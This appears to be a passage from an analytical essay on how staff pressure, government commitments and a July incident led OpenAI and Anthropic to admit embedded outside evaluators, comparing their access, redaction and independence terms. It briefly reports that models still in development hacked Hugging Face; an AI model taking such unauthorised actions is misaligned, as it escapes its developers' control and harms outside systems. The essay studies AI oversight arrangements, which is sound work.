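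Staff had asked for something like these audit laws two years before OpenAI accepted the idea. The employees who signed a letter backing SB 1047 in September 2024 were supporting yearly independent audits. Only 15 of them worked at OpenAI at the time, and the letter did not change the company's position. Between the letter and OpenAI's reversal, the incident occurred, the public grew more hostile to AI, and many in the industry came to believe that some regulation was inevitable.

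### Why the labs let evaluators inside

Both companies had used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests before release to GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Early in 2026, several developers went further and gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says they also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, although each company decided which parts METR could publish. Labs were therefore already giving outsiders more access before the incident, the *Pacing the Frontier* petition or Jacob Coxon's resignation.

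The new promise was to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who have continuing access to a lab, much as an employee does. The Hugging Face incident gave the labs a technical reason to admit them. Outside testers had usually examined finished models shortly before release, but the models that hacked Hugging Face had not yet reached that stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the argument is sound, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch a problem that occurs earlier in its development.

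In a September essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that every leading lab give a team such as METR's ongoing, employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would report incidents, examine how a company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

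Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, with support from several colleagues who stayed. By 12 September, Amodei had made his promise and Sam Altman had matched it. The dates suggest that the resignation led Anthropic to act sooner, though Amodei may already have been working on the essay. Outside testing had not been Coxon's main demand. Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the way to verify any agreement on the pace of AI. If he was responding to concerns raised by his staff, he chose the remedy himself, and it was a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than the ban Coxon had suggested.

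Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. The two companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and neither would want to look less careful than the other.

The government then added pressure. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included working with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) records that the company cited Amodei's promise and the accord when it announced METR's access two weeks later. Anthropic was then five weeks from its stock market listing, and the presence of outside evaluators may have reassured investors.

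### What Axios reported about the influence of staff

The best evidence that staff mattered comes from Curi, who reported for Axios on 2 October that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other labs. Researchers and other employees told her that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. An investor in OpenAI said that the heads of AI companies must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Officials in Washington complained that AI companies sometimes opposed proposals and sometimes supported them, and one source close to the administration thought researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

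The employees' claims are the weakest of these, because people who campaign for a change like to believe they caused it. But the employees could see the internal arguments, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company has "a lot of debate" about policy.

The officials' complaint is more persuasive because they had little reason to flatter the researchers. But officials watching a company from outside cannot easily tell whether its staff forced it to change its position or its executives changed their minds. Not everyone in the administration shared the complaint. A White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner and pointed to the accord.

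The investor's remark suggests that a shareholder can favour scrutiny for purely financial reasons. The engineer in the earlier examples owned $5 million of her company's shares and expected an outside test to cost her $25,000. Suppose that refusing the test would create a 10% chance that a group of leading researchers who care about safety leaves, and that losing them would lower the company's value by 10%. The refusal would then cost shareholders an expected 1% of their holdings, or $50,000 in her case. That is twice what she expects to lose from the test, so she should want it even if she has no interest in safety herself.

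This works only if the researchers who are hardest to replace would also leave over safety. Curi describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite, sometimes with favourable vesting schedules. Researchers whose shares vest quickly lose less by resigning, which strengthens their threat to leave. But the remark comes from one anonymous investor, who spoke of embracing regulation in general and did not describe any researcher threatening to leave unless OpenAI admitted outside testers.

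OpenAI's spokesperson instead attributed its policy ultimately to "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly the technology's capabilities were advancing. A company would probably prefer this account even if it were false, since it would not want governments or investors to think that its staff could overrule it. The July hack still makes the account believable, because within weeks of it OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53, a law it had previously opposed.

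The two explanations overlap, because executives learn what their models can do mainly from the researchers who build and test them. A researcher who shows Altman an alarming result influences company policy without signing anything, though the two might disagree about whether to call it pressure or evidence. But this influence depends on executives finding the result alarming, so it may do little for an employee who wants a test before anything has gone wrong.

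Curi also cites Greg Brockman's cancelled political donation and says that researchers complicated Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon. These cases show that employees can make a course of action awkward for their managers, but neither involved testing a model.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

On 1 October, two days after OpenAI signed the accord, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked METR to audit the incident independently, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

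OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, broken its policies and destroyed the trust their work required. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not say which policies it meant. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

All three rejected this account in a letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that, according to the letter,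 Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Nobody outside the company has publicly tested either account. OpenAI needs some rule about confidential information, since outside evaluators see information that would be valuable to rivals. The rules may also have been unclear. The three wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation.

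In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring, and to let safety staff go on talking to outside experts. This was the clearest public demand for external testing from current or former OpenAI staff in 2026, but the researchers made it almost four weeks after Altman's promise, when they no longer worked there. OpenAI agreed with the requests and said it was already finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out.

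The dismissals could still discourage other employees. Nobody has published how much unvested equity, if any, the three lost. In the earlier example, an engineer with $2 million unvested saw a 2% risk of losing it if she signed a petition, an expected loss of $40,000. If the dismissals led her to see a 5% risk of losing the equity by working closely with outside evaluators, her expected loss would be $100,000. Suspecting that Korbak was telling the truth would be enough for her to raise her estimate. Evaluators rely on employees like her to tell them where to look, so her caution would make their access less useful.

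### The terms OpenAI and Anthropic gave their evaluators

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. But the assessors' access was narrower than Altman had promised. The table compares the arrangements for which the most detail has been published.

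| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
| **Publication** | METR publishes its results, with no company veto | Two public reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
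| **Redaction** | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
| **Payment** | — | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| **Shares in the lab** | Anthropic says evaluators should hold none | — | OpenAI may screen staff for conflicts of interest |

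Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation will receive the full, unredacted findings. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

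Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the full access Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Staff pressure may have helped to produce Altman's promise, but it did not secure full access.

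One of Apollo's conditions is that it may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An employee can therefore alert Apollo to a problem, but Apollo cannot publish the details on the employee's word alone.

Anthropic's terms are more generous. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it gave the team equipment and a place to work. Still, the team has only six people to examine a company with more than 5,000 employees.

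The right to redact has already proved important. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That aim is reasonable, and it also protects the value of employees' shares, but the redactions leave readers to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

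Payment creates a different problem, because an evaluator that expects years of work from a client has an obvious reason not to upset that client. In September, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded the conflict of interest and said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

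Banning an evaluator from owning shares removes the price effect, but she may still hope to receive shares later. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job with equity equal to what he gave up. An unfavourable report could then cost him a fortune, even though he owns nothing in the company. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard Transluce uses to describe its independence would miss a pending job offer, recent employment at a lab and donors' stakes in AI companies. OpenAI's rules for its assessors do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict how soon a person may move between a lab and an evaluator.

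Such moves are common because evaluators and lab employees often belong to the same small community. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces former lab staff and shared funders across the evaluation groups. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab employees. These ties may help evaluators learn what worries people inside a lab, but they also make it harder to publish a report that could lower the value of a friend's shares. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there. A bank cannot withdraw a government supervisor's authority.
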